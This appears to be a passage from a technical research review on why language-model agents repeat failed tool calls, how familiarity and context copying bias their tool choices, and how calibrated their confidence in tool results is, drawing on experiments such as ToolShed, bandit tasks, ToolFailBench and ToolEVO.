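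Suppose a model initially chooses a familiar service 80 percent of the time (odds of 4 to 1) and a new one 20 percent of the time (1 to 4), and that an error from either service divides the odds of choosing that service again by four. The model will then return to the familiar service 50 percent of the time after that service fails (1 to 1), but to the new one only 6 percent of the time after the new one fails (1 to 16), even though the model responds equally strongly to both errors.

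If an error lowered the familiar service's odds only from 4 to 3, the model would return to it 75 percent of the time. That would be evidence that familiarity weakens the response to failure. The experimenter should therefore compare how much the odds change from those in step 2.

The experiment should also separate the effect of frequency from that of reputation. Text that describes a service as reliable, or shows many successful calls to it, gives a model some reason to keep calling it after an error. One version of the training text could therefore mention the service often without indicating whether it works, while another included successful calls. If only the second version made the model more persistent, the cause would be what the model had learned about the service's record.

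The number of runs needed is manageable. A researcher needs about 390 independent runs per condition to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between return rates of 50 and 60 percent at the usual 5 percent significance level. Blankenstein and colleagues ran 500 at each stage of their exposure experiment, and that number could serve as a starting point.

Researchers cannot retrain closed models in this way, but they could run a weaker version of the test with ToolMaze, which includes 44 groups of tools that can replace each other one for one. In each group, they could give one tool the name of a famous service and another an invented name, then swap the names in half the runs. Any difference in how long a model keeps calling a failing tool would come from the names. It might not come from familiarity alone, because a famous name also suggests a reliable service.

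## Measurements of why a failed call is repeated

The main alternative to the training-frequency explanation is context frequency, meaning that a model may repeat a failed call simply because the call is already in its context. Gumaan (2026) tested this in *Feedback That Backfires* by comparing the probability of the same call in contexts that differ only in whether and how they record the failed attempt.

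Gumaan traces the copying to induction heads, parts of a model that find an earlier occurrence of the text the model is writing and raise the probability of whatever followed it. Suppose the context already contains the failed call `find_contact(contact_name='Dana Bergmann')`. When the model writes `find_contact(` again, the induction heads make `contact_name` more likely to come next, whether or not the earlier call worked.

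### Corrective gain

Gumaan starts just before an agent makes a call that will fail. He computes the probability that the model writes exactly this call, then adds the call and its error message to the context and computes the probability again. The corrective gain is the difference between the logarithms:

corrective gain = ln p(call, before the failure) − ln p(call, after the failure)

The gain is positive if the error message makes the failed call less likely, as intended, and negative if recording the failure makes the same call more likely.

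The record of a failure contains both the text of the call and the information that it failed. To separate their effects, Gumaan replaces the error with a neutral message ("Call recorded") that does not indicate whether the call worked. This gives two terms:

copying term = ln p(call, after the call and a neutral message) − ln p(call, before the failure)

meaning term = ln p(call, after the call and its error) − ln p(call, after the call and a neutral message)

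The copying term and the meaning term add up to the corrective gain with its sign reversed. A model that copies its context and ignores errors would have a positive copying term and a meaning term of zero. Learning from errors would make the meaning term negative, possibly by enough to outweigh the copying. Gumaan also tried a message reporting that the call had succeeded, to check that the result did not depend on his neutral wording.

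The main tests took place in ToolShed, a simulated office with 12 tools for tasks such as finding contacts and scheduling meetings. Gumaan made each failing call by taking a correct call and adding one mistake, such as a wrong argument name or a person who doesn't exist. Every model therefore faced the same failures. If each model had been tested on its own mistakes, the larger models would have had harder items, because they make fewer simple mistakes.

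Every tool in ToolShed is available, so after a failed call it is usually right to try the same tool again, but never with an identical call. The test therefore measures exact repetition of a call rather than persistence with a tool in general.

### One call worked through

Suppose a user asks for Dana Bergmann's contact details. The correct call is `find_contact(name='Dana Bergmann')`, but the agent writes `contact_name` instead of `name`. The starting value in the table is made up, but the changes are averages that Gumaan measured for Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with about half a billion parameters.

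| What the context contains | ln p of the failed call | Probability of writing it |
|---|---|---|
| No attempt yet | −16.00 | 1 in 8.9 million |
| The call and a neutral message | −6.09 | 0.2% |
| The call and its error message | −2.09 | 12% |

The corrective gain is −16.00 − (−2.09) = −13.91. The copying term is −6.09 − (−16.00) = 9.91, and the meaning term is −2.09 − (−6.09) = 4.00. Copying therefore accounts for 71 percent of the total increase of 13.91.

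The probability of a whole call is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so moderate changes in each token's probability multiply into a very large change for the call. In this example, the failed call becomes about a million times as likely, but the model would still write something else 88 percent of the time. A strongly negative gain therefore doesn't always lead to a visible loop.

### Results in six small models

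Gumaan tested six models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. Recording the failure made the failed call more likely in 90 to 100 percent of items, depending on the model. The corrective gain was negative in all six models and averaged −17.38, or −1.03 per token, which means that each token of the failed call became about 2.8 times as likely on average.

He also calculated the failed call's share of the probability among four candidates: the failed call, the correct call and two other wrong calls. The last column of the table shows how often a model would repeat the failed call word for word if the software always took the most probable token. Before the failure, this figure was zero for every model.

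| Model | Copying term | Meaning term | Share among four calls, before | Share among four calls, after | Exact repeats after the failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 21.69 | 2.23 | 0.14 | 0.88 | 43% |
| SmolLM2-360M | 16.08 | 2.54 | 0.12 | 0.75 | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 9.91 | 4.00 | 0.01 | 0.60 | 3% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 18.25 | 2.78 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9.42 | 3.26 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0% |
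| SmolLM2-1.7B | 11.67 | 2.24 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 27% |

On average, the failed call's share rose from 0.06 to 0.54, and the models made exactly the same call again in 19 percent of items. But two of the six models never did, and most of the repeats came from the SmolLM2 family.

Copying accounted for 83 percent of the average effect. The meaning term was small but positive in every model, so the error message made the failed call slightly more likely than the neutral message did. Gumaan suggests this is because an error message often names the tool and the argument again. Another, more sensible reason may be that the step still has to be done after an error, whereas "Call recorded" suggests that the agent can move on.

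Putting the failed call in the context also raised the correct call's log-probability, as would be expected if copying makes any similar call more likely. The rise averaged 4.3, about 13 less than the rise for the failed call. In two of the models, Gumaan also tried a context containing a different failed call that shared most of its words with the call he was scoring. The scored call's log-probability was then 13.7 lower than when the context contained that call itself, so much of the effect depends on the exact text.

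Gumaan repeated the main test with three of the models on Python functions he had broken with a single edit, using the Python interpreter's real output as the error message. The effect per token was about the same. Here the meaning term was slightly negative, which suggests that the models made some use of the error, but copying outweighed this effect by a median of about 61 to one.

Gumaan also found that, in two of the models, the log-probability of the failed call rose by another 3.3 after a second identical failure in a row, and by 4.0 in total after a third. These models were therefore continuing the pattern in their context instead of updating as an ideal agent would.

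### Remedies that act on the text of the call

If copying is the main cause, removing the call's text from the context should help more than improving the error message. Gumaan had the harness replace the failed call with a short description of what went wrong, for example that attempt 1 with `find_contact` failed because it used an unknown argument name. This removed 76 percent of the effect. Exact repeats disappeared in five models and fell to 2 percent in SmolLM2-360M.

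In two models, a bare note that attempt 1 had failed lowered the call's log-probability by 18.6, compared with 16.4 for a full description of the failure, so the reduction did not depend on the diagnosis. An agent may still need the diagnosis to work out a better call.

Changing the message while leaving the call in place had little effect in the same two models. Neither a very short error nor a long one with advice on the correct arguments made a clear difference. An instruction not to repeat failed calls changed the log-probability by only +0.07, which is indistinguishable from zero. An error message that quoted the failed call raised it by 0.71, probably because the context then contained a second copy. (A later section covers how error messages affect models of 3 to 70 billion parameters.)

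Another remedy, a decoder ban, leaves the context unchanged and prevents the model from writing the failed call again. The software keeps a list of failed calls and, when the model is one token away from completing one, sets the probability of that token to zero. Blocking the first token would also prevent the model from writing a corrected call that starts the same way.

Gumaan then let Qwen2.5-0.5B work on 24 ToolShed tasks by itself, with up to six calls per task. The model always generated the most probable next token.

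| What the harness does with a failed call | Tasks solved | Failed calls that exactly repeat an earlier one | Runs that end in a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the call and the error | 42% | 31% | 29% |
| Keeps both and adds "do not repeat" | 58% | 24% | 17% |
| Replaces the call with a description | 33% | 16% | 8% |
| Keeps both and bans the exact call | 42% | 8% | 12% |
| Uses a description and a ban | 33% | 7% | 4% |
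| Deletes the call and the error | 33% | 80% | 67% |

With only 24 tasks, the changes in repetition from the instruction alone and from the description alone could both be due to chance. The evidence against the instruction therefore comes mainly from the probability measurements. The instruction did raise the number of solved tasks by a statistically clear margin, but Gumaan could not identify why. The ban clearly reduced repetition, and deleting the failure clearly increased it.

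Deleting the failed attempt restores the exact context in which the model made the mistake, so software that always takes the most probable token produces the same call again. Gumaan concludes that the context after a failure must differ from the context before it and must not contain the failed call.

Some randomness in the output can also break the loop. In *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026) sampled at a temperature of 0.8 and cut the history back to the latest turn whenever it reached 12 turns. Across eight environments, such as mazes and online shopping, cutting the history raised Qwen3-8B's average score from 54.4 to 68.9 and GPT-4o-mini's from 64.6 to 71.1, compared with keeping all of it. The cuts deleted successful turns along with failed ones, so the gain did not come only from removing errors.

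Wan and colleagues also found a sign of copying inside the open models they examined. As a model wrote a response, each token attended strongly to tokens at about the same position in its earlier responses, as if the model were following a template. This attention weakened by about 7 percent when the harness cleared the history. The measurement shows that the attention pattern and the repetition occur together, but not that the pattern causes the repetition.

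None of Gumaan's measures against copying raised the number of solved tasks, partly because 18 percent of the agent's actions were ordinary sentences where the harness needed a tool call. In one task, the agent had to save the result of a unit conversion and sent the same invalid `write_file` call five times. With the ban in place, it kept the invalid part and added pieces of the error message as an extra argument. When the failed call was replaced with a description, the model wrote the same call again without a copy to work from, presumably because the request and the tool schemas still led it there.

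### Whether large models do the same

The effect was weaker in the larger models of each family. In the SmolLM2 family, the average gain was −23.9 for the 135M model, −18.6 for the 360M and −13.9 for the 1.7B. A line fitted to all six models, with size on a logarithmic scale, reaches zero at 37.6 billion parameters.

Gumaan rejects this as a prediction. When he left out one model at a time, the crossing point ranged from 20 to 79 billion parameters, far beyond the largest model he tested. In larger models, the copying term might keep shrinking or the meaning term might become strongly negative, and his data cannot show which. In ToolShed, he also prompted the models to reply with only a tool call, so they could not reason about the error first.

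Experiments with larger models suggest that size alone doesn't stop earlier errors from leading to new ones. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had models keep a running total of numbers over 100 turns, and rewrote the history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers were wrong. The more errors the history contained, the more often the model made a new mistake in turn 100, even in models with more than 200 billion parameters. Qwen3 models that reasoned in writing before each answer did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning did not refer back to those answers.

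In that task, the model makes new mistakes and doesn't necessarily repeat an old one. Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) measured repetition more directly in *Pigeonholing*. They gave seven open models of 2 to 9 billion parameters difficult four-option questions, after a conversation in which the model appeared to have already given a particular wrong answer several times. They picked this answer at random from the three wrong ones, so a model that ignored the conversation would match it in about a third of its mistakes. After two copies of the wrong answer, 45 to 87 percent of the models' mistakes matched it, and after ten copies, 75 to 99 percent did.

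Even a wrong answer that a model was unlikely to choose could therefore become its usual mistake. Gumaan's results also indicate that repetition does not require a strong preference from training, since no model would have written any of the failed calls as its first choice.

Nam and colleagues also found that GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did much worse at spatial reasoning and programming when the conversation contained wrong answers. But nobody in these conversations pointed out the mistakes, and Sinha and colleagues didn't tell their models about errors either. The results show that large models can copy errors, but not whether an explicit error message would stop this.

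### Frequent actions in bandit experiments

Bandit experiments do give the model evidence about each action through rewards. Schmied and colleagues described a room with coloured buttons to three sizes of Google's Gemma2 model. Each button gives a random reward that varies around a fixed average, which the model doesn't know. The model has 50 presses to collect as much reward as it can, and its context lists the earlier presses and their rewards.

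To test for frequency bias, the team started with a short history of random presses among ten buttons, then repeated the last press up to 100 times. They classified the model's next choice as the most frequent button, the button with the best reward so far, or any other. A button that was both most frequent and best counted as best, so a choice classified as most frequent always meant the model had passed over a better option.

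Gemma2 2B chose the most frequent button 96 percent of the time, compared with 14 percent for the 27B model. As repetitions increased, the 2B model became more certain of its choice and the 27B model became less certain.

This bias comes from frequency in the context, because the experimenters created it by repeating a button press. They used five different buttons for the repetitions, so a preference for one common colour word cannot explain it. They also note that "blue" is more common than "magenta" in pre-training data, and to control for such effects, they shuffle the buttons' labels at every step. They report how much the model explored under that control, but not whether the frequency bias changed.

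The difference between the 2B and 27B models suggests that larger models can avoid copying an action when their context shows that it works badly. This would also fit the results from Sinha's and Nam's teams, where the large models had no such evidence. But a low reward for pressing a button is a much simpler signal than a failed search, and Gemini-3-Flash often repeated identical calls in the database and search tests described earlier.

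### Greediness and the gap between knowing and doing

The 27B model had a different weakness, which the team calls greediness. It kept choosing the best button it had already tried and left others untested. The team measured this with action coverage, the share of available buttons that the model had pressed at least once. With ten buttons and written reasoning, the 2B model covered 40 percent and the 9B and 27B models covered 65 percent. Without reasoning, all three covered about 25 percent. Coverage hardly grew after the first ten presses.

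Greediness and frequency bias can both make an agent keep calling a familiar tool, but they lead to different behaviour when that tool breaks. A greedy agent may never try a new weather service while the familiar one works, but it should switch once another service it has tried has a better record. An agent with frequency bias may keep calling the broken service because that service's name appears so often in the recent history.

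Hayes and colleagues also found that, in several of their bandit tasks, models favoured options that had usually beaten the alternative shown beside them, even when a different option had a higher average reward. An agent could similarly overrate a tool because it had only compared it with a poor one. This bias depends on the results in the context, not on how often the tool appears there.

Schmied's team also tested whether a model that can work out how to explore does so. They asked Gemma2 27B to calculate the upper-confidence-bound score of every button and then act on the result. Its calculations identified the right button 87 percent of the time. In those cases, it pressed that button only 21 percent of the time and the best one it had already tried 58 percent of the time (the paper's introduction gives 64 percent). The team calls this the knowing-doing gap.

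A similar gap may exist after tool errors, since the agents in Kraishan's tests usually treated an error message as a sign of a problem but sometimes kept calling the tool. But the bandit result is about exploration and doesn't show that the same gap causes repeated calls.

### What reinforcement learning and added exploration changed

Schmied and colleagues suspected that frequency bias comes from training by imitation, so they trained the 2B and 9B models with reinforcement learning. The models wrote out their reasoning, pressed a button and received its reward. Training then made reasoning that led to high rewards more likely. The team used a pool of 512 bandits so that the models could not memorise which button was best.

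Both models earned more after training. The 2B model's coverage of ten buttons rose by 12 percentage points, though it fell early in training. Its frequency bias also weakened when the history contained at most ten repetitions: it chose the most frequent button 35 percent of the time, down from 70 percent. The bias remained strong when the history contained many repetitions.

Adding exploration directly worked better than relying on rewards alone. When the model received a bonus reward of 1 for each button it pressed for the first time in a task, coverage after training was about 70 percent, compared with 50 percent without the bonus. The largest improvement came from having the model try every button once at the start. Gemma2 27B then performed nearly as well as the upper-confidence-bound rule, so it could use the results well once it had them.

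Trying everything once takes little time with ten buttons, but it takes much longer with thousands of tools and is dangerous if some of them send payments. It also would not necessarily stop an agent from copying a failed call later in the task.

Other training methods try to reduce copying directly. Nam and colleagues planted wrong answers in the conversation during reinforcement learning. When the test conversations also contained wrong answers from the model, accuracy was on average 43 percent higher, in relative terms, than after ordinary reinforcement learning. But the models did not reliably get better at correcting their own mistakes over several attempts, so a model can learn to ignore a misleading history and still be unable to find the right answer.

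Wan and colleagues had a model propose one action given a long history and another given a short one, then trained it to prefer the second. Qwen3-8B's average score with the full history rose from 54.4 to 59.0, but Llama 3.1-8B's fell from 48.3 to 47.9.

### How the tool prior and copying could combine

Training frequency and context frequency could both contribute to the same loop. The tool prior would make the agent likely to call a familiar service first, and copying from the context would then lead it to repeat the call after it failed. None of these experiments tested this inference.

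If this is right, logs of agent runs could be misleading. Suppose an agent tries a familiar weather service first in 80 of 100 tasks and a new one first in the other 20. The first service it tries is always down, and the agent gets stuck repeating the call half the time with each service. The logs would contain 40 loops with the familiar service and 10 with the new one. The agent would seem to trust the familiar service too much, although it was equally likely to get stuck with either.

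The prior could also affect what happens after the first failure. Gumaan notes that copying is most dangerous when the failed call was already plausible, because copying multiplies the call's initial probability. Nam and colleagues' experiment, which used randomly chosen mistakes, suggests that the initial probability may matter less when the context contains more copies.

Training could have a further effect if models copied earlier calls more strongly when the tool was familiar, or if errors from familiar tools affected them less. The experiment proposed in the previous section could test this by comparing corrective gain for the familiar and new services. A more negative gain for the familiar service would mean that familiarity strengthens the tendency to repeat a failed call, as well as making the call more likely in the first place.

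## Measurements of confidence in tool use

Researchers use token probabilities or a model's stated confidence to estimate its confidence that a tool call will work. Repeating a failed call does not by itself show overconfidence, since the model may be copying text already in its context.

### Choice probability, stated confidence and calibration

The probability that a model gives to writing a call is easy to compute but hard to read as confidence. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, take the token that opens a tool call and compare it with the most probable alternative:

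P(call) = p(tool token) / (p(tool token) + p(best other token))

P(call) is the chance that the model calls a tool at all. If the two tokens have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2, P(call) is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2), or 75 percent. It may be high even if the tool is likely to fail. The probability of a complete call can be low even for a reliable tool, because it is the product of the probabilities of the call's tokens. A call of ten tokens, each with a probability of 0.95, has a probability of only 0.60.

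A researcher can also ask the model how likely it is to be right. The model generates an answer such as "90 percent" the same way it generates any other text, so this stated confidence may not match its token probabilities.

When either measure is well calibrated, about 80 percent of the things a model holds with 80 percent confidence turn out right. Suppose an agent makes 100 calls to two weather services and states its confidence before each one:

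| Service | Calls | Stated confidence | Calls that work | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 60 | 90% | 45 (75%) | 15 points too high |
| New | 40 | 60% | 26 (65%) | 5 points too low |

The expected calibration error is the average size of these differences, weighted by the number of calls. Here it is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11. This invented agent fits the usual explanation, since it overrates only the familiar service, but the 0.11 figure alone does not show this. An agent that stated 71 percent before every call would have an overall error of zero, but its confidence would not help in choosing between the services.

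*MICE for CATs* (Subramani, Eisner and colleagues, 2025) measured calibration for tool calls in three Llama 3 models with 3 or 8 billion parameters. The models answered 750 requests covering 50 APIs. To measure confidence in each call, the team multiplied the probabilities of its tokens, leaving out formatting. They then checked whether the call matched the reference answer. The calibration error was between 0.184 and 0.312.

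The models were too confident at the high probabilities an agent would act on. Suppose a correct call gains 1 point and a wrong one loses 9, so an agent should call a tool only if it is more than 90 percent sure. An agent that trusted the raw probabilities would have lost between 0.32 and 1.53 points per request, which is worse than never calling a tool. A simple correction, based on how often earlier calls with similar probabilities had been right, cut the calibration error to 0.05 or less. These figures measure only whether the model wrote the correct call, which can still fail if the service is broken.

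### Search engines and code runners

*The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, January 2026) tested whether access to a tool changes a model's stated confidence. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct answered questions without tools, then with a prompt that let it use one, and then after reinforcement learning with the tool. The tool was a search engine for factual questions and a Python code runner for mathematics. The team compared the model's confidence only on questions it got wrong in all three settings, so differences in question difficulty could not account for a change.

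| Questions | Tool | Confidence without the tool | With the tool, prompted | With the tool, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | Search | 87.9% | 90.1% | 94.8% |
| HotpotQA | Search | 85.9% | 91.1% | 96.7% |
| AIME 2024 | Code | 96.8% | 91.5% | 86.8% |
| AIME 2025 | Code | 96.8% | 90.4% | 87.9% |
| MATH-500 | Code | 97.1% | 91.3% | 89.0% |

Search made the model more confident in its wrong answers, while code made it less confident. Even with code, it was still nearly 90 percent confident in its wrong answers. On AIME 2025, a set of hard competition problems, the trained code agent solved about 20 percent and had a calibration error of 0.69. The trained search agent had a calibration error of 0.53 on NQ.

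Xuan and colleagues attribute the contrast to error signals. A code runner reports syntax errors and crashes, which alert the agent to a problem. A search engine returns results for almost any query, so the agent may mistake getting results for finding support for its answer. This explanation is plausible, but the team did not test it by hiding the code runner's errors or by making the search engine report that it had found nothing useful. They also used different kinds of questions and different training methods for the two tools, and compared them on only one small model.

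Rewards may contribute too. If training rewards only correct answers, a model loses nothing by being sure of a wrong one. Xuan and colleagues therefore tried a reward that depends on the stated confidence q, on a scale from 0 to 1:

- A correct answer earns 1 + β₁(1 − (1 − q)²), which is always at least 1.
- A wrong answer earns −β₂q², which is never more than 0.

The constants β₁ and β₂ set how much confidence affects the reward. With this reward, the search agent's calibration error on NQ fell from 0.53 to 0.30, and its accuracy rose slightly, from 43.1 to 45.5 percent. An older formula cut the error to 0.09, but accuracy dropped to 22.3 percent. Under that formula, wrong and correct answers received the same reward at zero confidence, so the model could avoid penalties by reporting low confidence instead of answering correctly.

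### Failures that an agent can and cannot see

If error signals reduce confidence, an agent should become less confident in a weather service after an HTTP 500 but not after a false forecast that looks normal. Kraishan's finding that agents noticed explicit errors far more often than silent ones is consistent with this. The finding also makes overconfidence a less plausible explanation for repeated calls after an error message, because the message should have reduced the agent's confidence.

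A model may repeat a failed call even after a clear error. *SMART* (Qian, Acikgoz et al., 2025) describes an agent whose Python code used the function `ceil` without importing it. Python returned an error because it could not find the function, but the agent's next call used `ceil` again without the import. This problem persisted in the models that the team had trained to use tools more selectively. The example shows that the agent failed to use the error, but the agent may not have been particularly confident in its second attempt.

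There is much more evidence of misplaced trust when tools fail silently. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) secretly altered what tools returned to 14 models. They replaced correct answers in search results with plausible wrong ones, such as naming a former German chancellor instead of the current one. In the code runner, they multiplied or divided each printed number by a factor between 1.01 and 2, and in half of the problems they also reversed its sign.

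On average, the models repeated the false answer in 68.0 percent of search runs and 35.5 percent of code runs. The rates were still 56.4 and 33.5 percent on questions the models could answer correctly without a tool. GPT-5.4 nano solved about 94 percent of the arithmetic problems without a tool, but accepted a false result on 60 percent of those.

Neither tool returned an error in this test, so error messages cannot explain why the models accepted more from search than from code. Arithmetic is easier to check than search results, and a reversed sign stands out.

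In code runs where two Qwen3 reasoning models gave the false result, their written reasoning mentioned a conflict 88 percent of the time for one model and 96 percent for the other. Across all 14 models, only 4.2 percent of the final answers that repeated a false search or code result included a warning to the user. A model can therefore rely on a tool even when its written reasoning expresses doubt about the output. Calling this overconfidence assumes that the model believed the output, which nobody measured.

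One comparison suggests that models defer to output because it comes from a tool. Six models accepted false code output in 40.2 percent of runs when it came from their own tool call, but in 1.8 percent when the user supplied the same output. The two conditions also differed in whether the model could call tools. The source made little difference for search results.

Information about reliability also had little effect on the six models. When Yang and colleagues labelled search results as having low reliability and told the models to consider the label, acceptance of false answers fell only from 75.4 to 70.3 percent. Average acceptance ranged from 71.1 to 72.4 percent when the source was named as Wikipedia, Reuters, Reddit or X. A famous and trusted name therefore made the models hardly more likely to accept false answers, although these were names of sources within a search tool, not of tools.

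### When accepting a result is correct

*ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) has 1,000 tasks in fields such as finance and medicine, and 750 of them require a tool. In those 750 tasks, a simulated tool returns a value that contradicts what the model has probably memorised, and the model passes only if it uses the tool's value. Yang and colleagues, by contrast, would count a model that did this with their altered results as relying too much on the tool.

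Both ways of scoring make sense, because the tool is right by design in one test and wrong in the other. But a model may receive the same evidence in both tests, a surprising value from a tool that normally works. Calibration matters because the rate at which a model accepts such values shows excessive trust only when compared with how often the tool is right.

Many failures in ToolFailBench come from using tools too little. The 19 models skipped a necessary tool in 12 to 29 percent of tasks, but 17 of them ignored a tool's result in at most 5.5 percent. The best model, Grok-4.3, called the tool and used its result properly in 86.3 percent of tasks.

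The two exceptions were Llama-3.1 models. The 8B version ignored the tool's result in 30.4 percent of the tasks that required a tool. It also called a tool in 98.4 percent of the 250 tasks that required none. A model can call tools almost indiscriminately and still ignore what they return, so frequent calling is a poor measure of trust.

The word "overconfidence" is also confusing because *Alignment for Efficient Tool Calling of Large Language Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses it for too much confidence in the model's own knowledge, rather than in a tool. An overconfident model in this sense answers by itself when it should call a tool. When the researchers added more tool calls to the training data, this kind of overconfidence became less common, but unnecessary calls became more common.

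### Why models call tools they do not need

Qian and colleagues define the tool overuse rate as the share of all questions on which a model calls a tool even though it can answer without one. If a model can answer 80 percent of questions alone and calls a tool on half of those, the rate is 40 percent. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the rate was 66 percent for Llama-3.1-8B and 30 percent for Mistral-7B.

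Soni found almost no unnecessary calls outside the Llama-3.1 family. His prompt told models when to answer directly, which may be part of the reason.

*The Tool-Overuse Illusion* attributes tool overuse partly to models misjudging what they know. The researchers had models attempt each mathematics problem 1,024 times without tools, then gave them a Python code runner. Qwen3-8B averaged 2.2 calls per problem even on those it had solved without tools more than 90 percent of the time. Across the whole range of success rates without tools, higher success did not lead to fewer calls.

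The study's other explanation is that reinforcement learning usually rewards correct answers without penalizing tool calls. Under that reward, calling a tool is worthwhile whenever it improves the chance of success, however slightly. Suppose a model is right 95 percent of the time alone and 96 percent of the time with code. If a correct answer earns 1 point and calls carry no penalty, the model should always run code, because doing so raises its expected score by 0.01 points. A penalty of 0.05 points per call would outweigh that gain.

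The training results support this account. When Qwen2.5-7B was trained with rewards only for correct answers, its tool calls rose from 2.2 to 6.8 per validation problem. Further training with a penalty of 0.05 per call reduced the average to 1.7 calls per problem across three tests, compared with 5.1 under the original reward, and lowered accuracy by about 1 percentage point. A model could therefore call too many tools while judging both its own ability and the tools correctly. The study also proposes that models treat tool outputs as almost certainly right, but it infers this from their behaviour rather than from measurements of their confidence.

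Cheng and colleagues found mistakes in both directions. They counted a tool as necessary for a particular model if the model failed a question at least once in ten attempts without it. Four models then answered 4,000 arithmetic problems with a calculator available and 817 factual questions with a search tool. The table gives the percentage of all questions on which each model made a mistake:

| Model | Arithmetic, unnecessary call | Arithmetic, missing call | Factual, unnecessary call | Factual, missing call |
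|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 38.2 | 3.5 | 13.2 | 17.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.0 | 14.5 | 23.1 | 18.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.4 | 30.1 | 14.9 | 15.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 15.0 | 39.0 | 12.7 | 20.1 |

The two kinds of mistake together total 26.5 to 54.0 percent in arithmetic and 30.8 to 41.8 percent for factual questions. The exact totals depend on the strict definition of needing the tool, which includes a model that is right nine times out of ten without it.

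The team also trained a simple classifier to predict from a model's internal activity whether it needed a tool. In the two models whose errors they traced, most mistakes happened when the classifier was right but the model acted differently. When the team used the classifier's prediction to decide whether Qwen3-8B called the calculator, mistakes on new arithmetic problems fell from 41.6 to 9.4 percent.

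This complicates the claim that models misjudge their knowledge. The model seems to contain information about what it can do, at least for arithmetic, but that information has too little influence on whether it calls a tool. However, a classifier can extract information that the model never uses, so its success does not prove that the model "knows" it needs a tool.

### Confidence and training frequency

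Overuse of tools in general is not evidence that models trust frequently seen tools too much. Cheng and colleagues offered one suitable tool for each kind of question, and *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* measured unnecessary calls with a single code runner, so neither study compared a familiar tool with an unfamiliar one. Qwen3-8B used the calculator too much and the Llama models used it too little, so the popularity of calculators alone cannot explain the results.

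A literature search found no study that relates a model's confidence in a tool to how often the tool appeared in its training data. Chen and colleagues wrote of "extreme confidence" in outdated tools to explain a fall in performance, not to report a measurement of confidence.

Contrary to the usual explanation, models could be more overconfident with rare tools than with familiar ones. In the cloud-service test described earlier, StarCoder2-15B made valid calls to 89 percent of common APIs and 25 percent of rare ones. If it had been 80 percent confident in every call, it would have been underconfident by 9 points with the common APIs and overconfident by 55 points with the rare ones. A model that is more confident with familiar tools would be overconfident with them only if its confidence exceeded its higher success rate.

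Researchers could test directly for overconfidence in frequently seen tools by taking a model with public training data, counting how often each tool appears in that data, and asking the model to estimate the chance that its next call will work, both before and after the same error. It would be evidence of overconfidence if the model's estimates stayed well above the actual success rate after errors from common tools, but not after the same errors from rare ones.

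## Training on fixed tools and on changing tools: the ToolEVO experiments

The phrase "extreme confidence" comes from an experiment, first posted in October 2024, that bears on all three parts of the usual explanation. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned some copies of the same models on tools that stayed the same and others on tools that changed. They then gave all the copies outdated instructions and compared their performance. They call their training method ToolEVO and their test ToolQA-D.

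### Outdated instructions and a changed server

ToolQA-D has 1,430 test questions about seven collections of data, such as flight records, coffee prices and personal calendars. To answer them, a model must call tools that load a database, filter it or run Python code, for example. The prompt always describes the original tools and includes worked examples that use them. The server runs one of three versions, two of which GPT-4 produced by altering the originals:

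| Tools on the server | Call that loads a database | Model that trained on this version |
|---|---|---|
| Original | `LoadDB` with the argument `DBName` | Fixed-tool model |
| Practised changes | `InitializeDatabase` with `DatabaseName` | ToolEVO |
| Unseen changes | `Init_DB` with `DatabaseName` | Neither |

If a model calls an outdated tool correctly, it receives an error message with the name of the replacement and an example of its arguments. Other mistakes, such as a wrong argument name, produce a vague message with a request to try again.

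The unseen changes use new names but otherwise resemble the practised ones. For example, in both versions the Python tool accepts only code that begins with a fixed phrase. Success with the unseen changes therefore shows that a model can handle new names, but not that it can handle other kinds of change.

### How ToolEVO collects its examples

ToolEVO uses Monte Carlo tree search, which treats the possible sequences of actions as a branching tree and spends most of its effort on promising branches. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026), a survey, describes the wider use of this method to generate training data for language models. In ToolEVO, each round has four steps:

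1. **Selection.** Starting from the question, the search repeatedly follows the action with the highest score until it reaches a point that it has not yet extended.
2. **Expansion.** The model proposes five next actions, each consisting of some reasoning and a tool call, and the harness runs the calls.
3. **Rollout.** The model continues from one of these actions until the task ends. A correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns −1.
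4. **Backpropagation.** The search updates the average reward and the number of visits for every action on the path.

The score in the selection step comes from a rule called PUCT:

score = Q + 1.25 × P × √N / (1 + n)

Here Q is the action's average reward so far, and P is the probability the model gives the action. N is the number of visits to the current point in the tree, and n is the number of times the search has taken this action from there. As in the upper-confidence-bound rule, an action's bonus shrinks as the search repeats it. But PUCT also multiplies the bonus by P, the model's prior, so the search tries familiar actions first.

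Suppose the model has just read that `InitializeDatabase` has replaced `LoadDB`. It still gives a probability of 90 percent to calling `LoadDB` again and 10 percent to calling the replacement. The model sometimes recovers later, so half of the paths through `LoadDB` succeed and their average reward is zero. The untried replacement also starts at zero. If all visits so far have gone to `LoadDB`, the scores are:

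| Visits so far | Score of `LoadDB` | Score of `InitializeDatabase` |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.40 |

The familiar call scores higher until the eighth visit, after which the search switches to the new one. If every path through `LoadDB` had failed, the search would have switched after one visit, because the familiar call would have scored −0.44 and the new one 0.13.

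The search can choose only among actions that the model generates, so no bonus would help if the model never wrote the new name. The error message makes that omission much less likely because it puts the name into the context.

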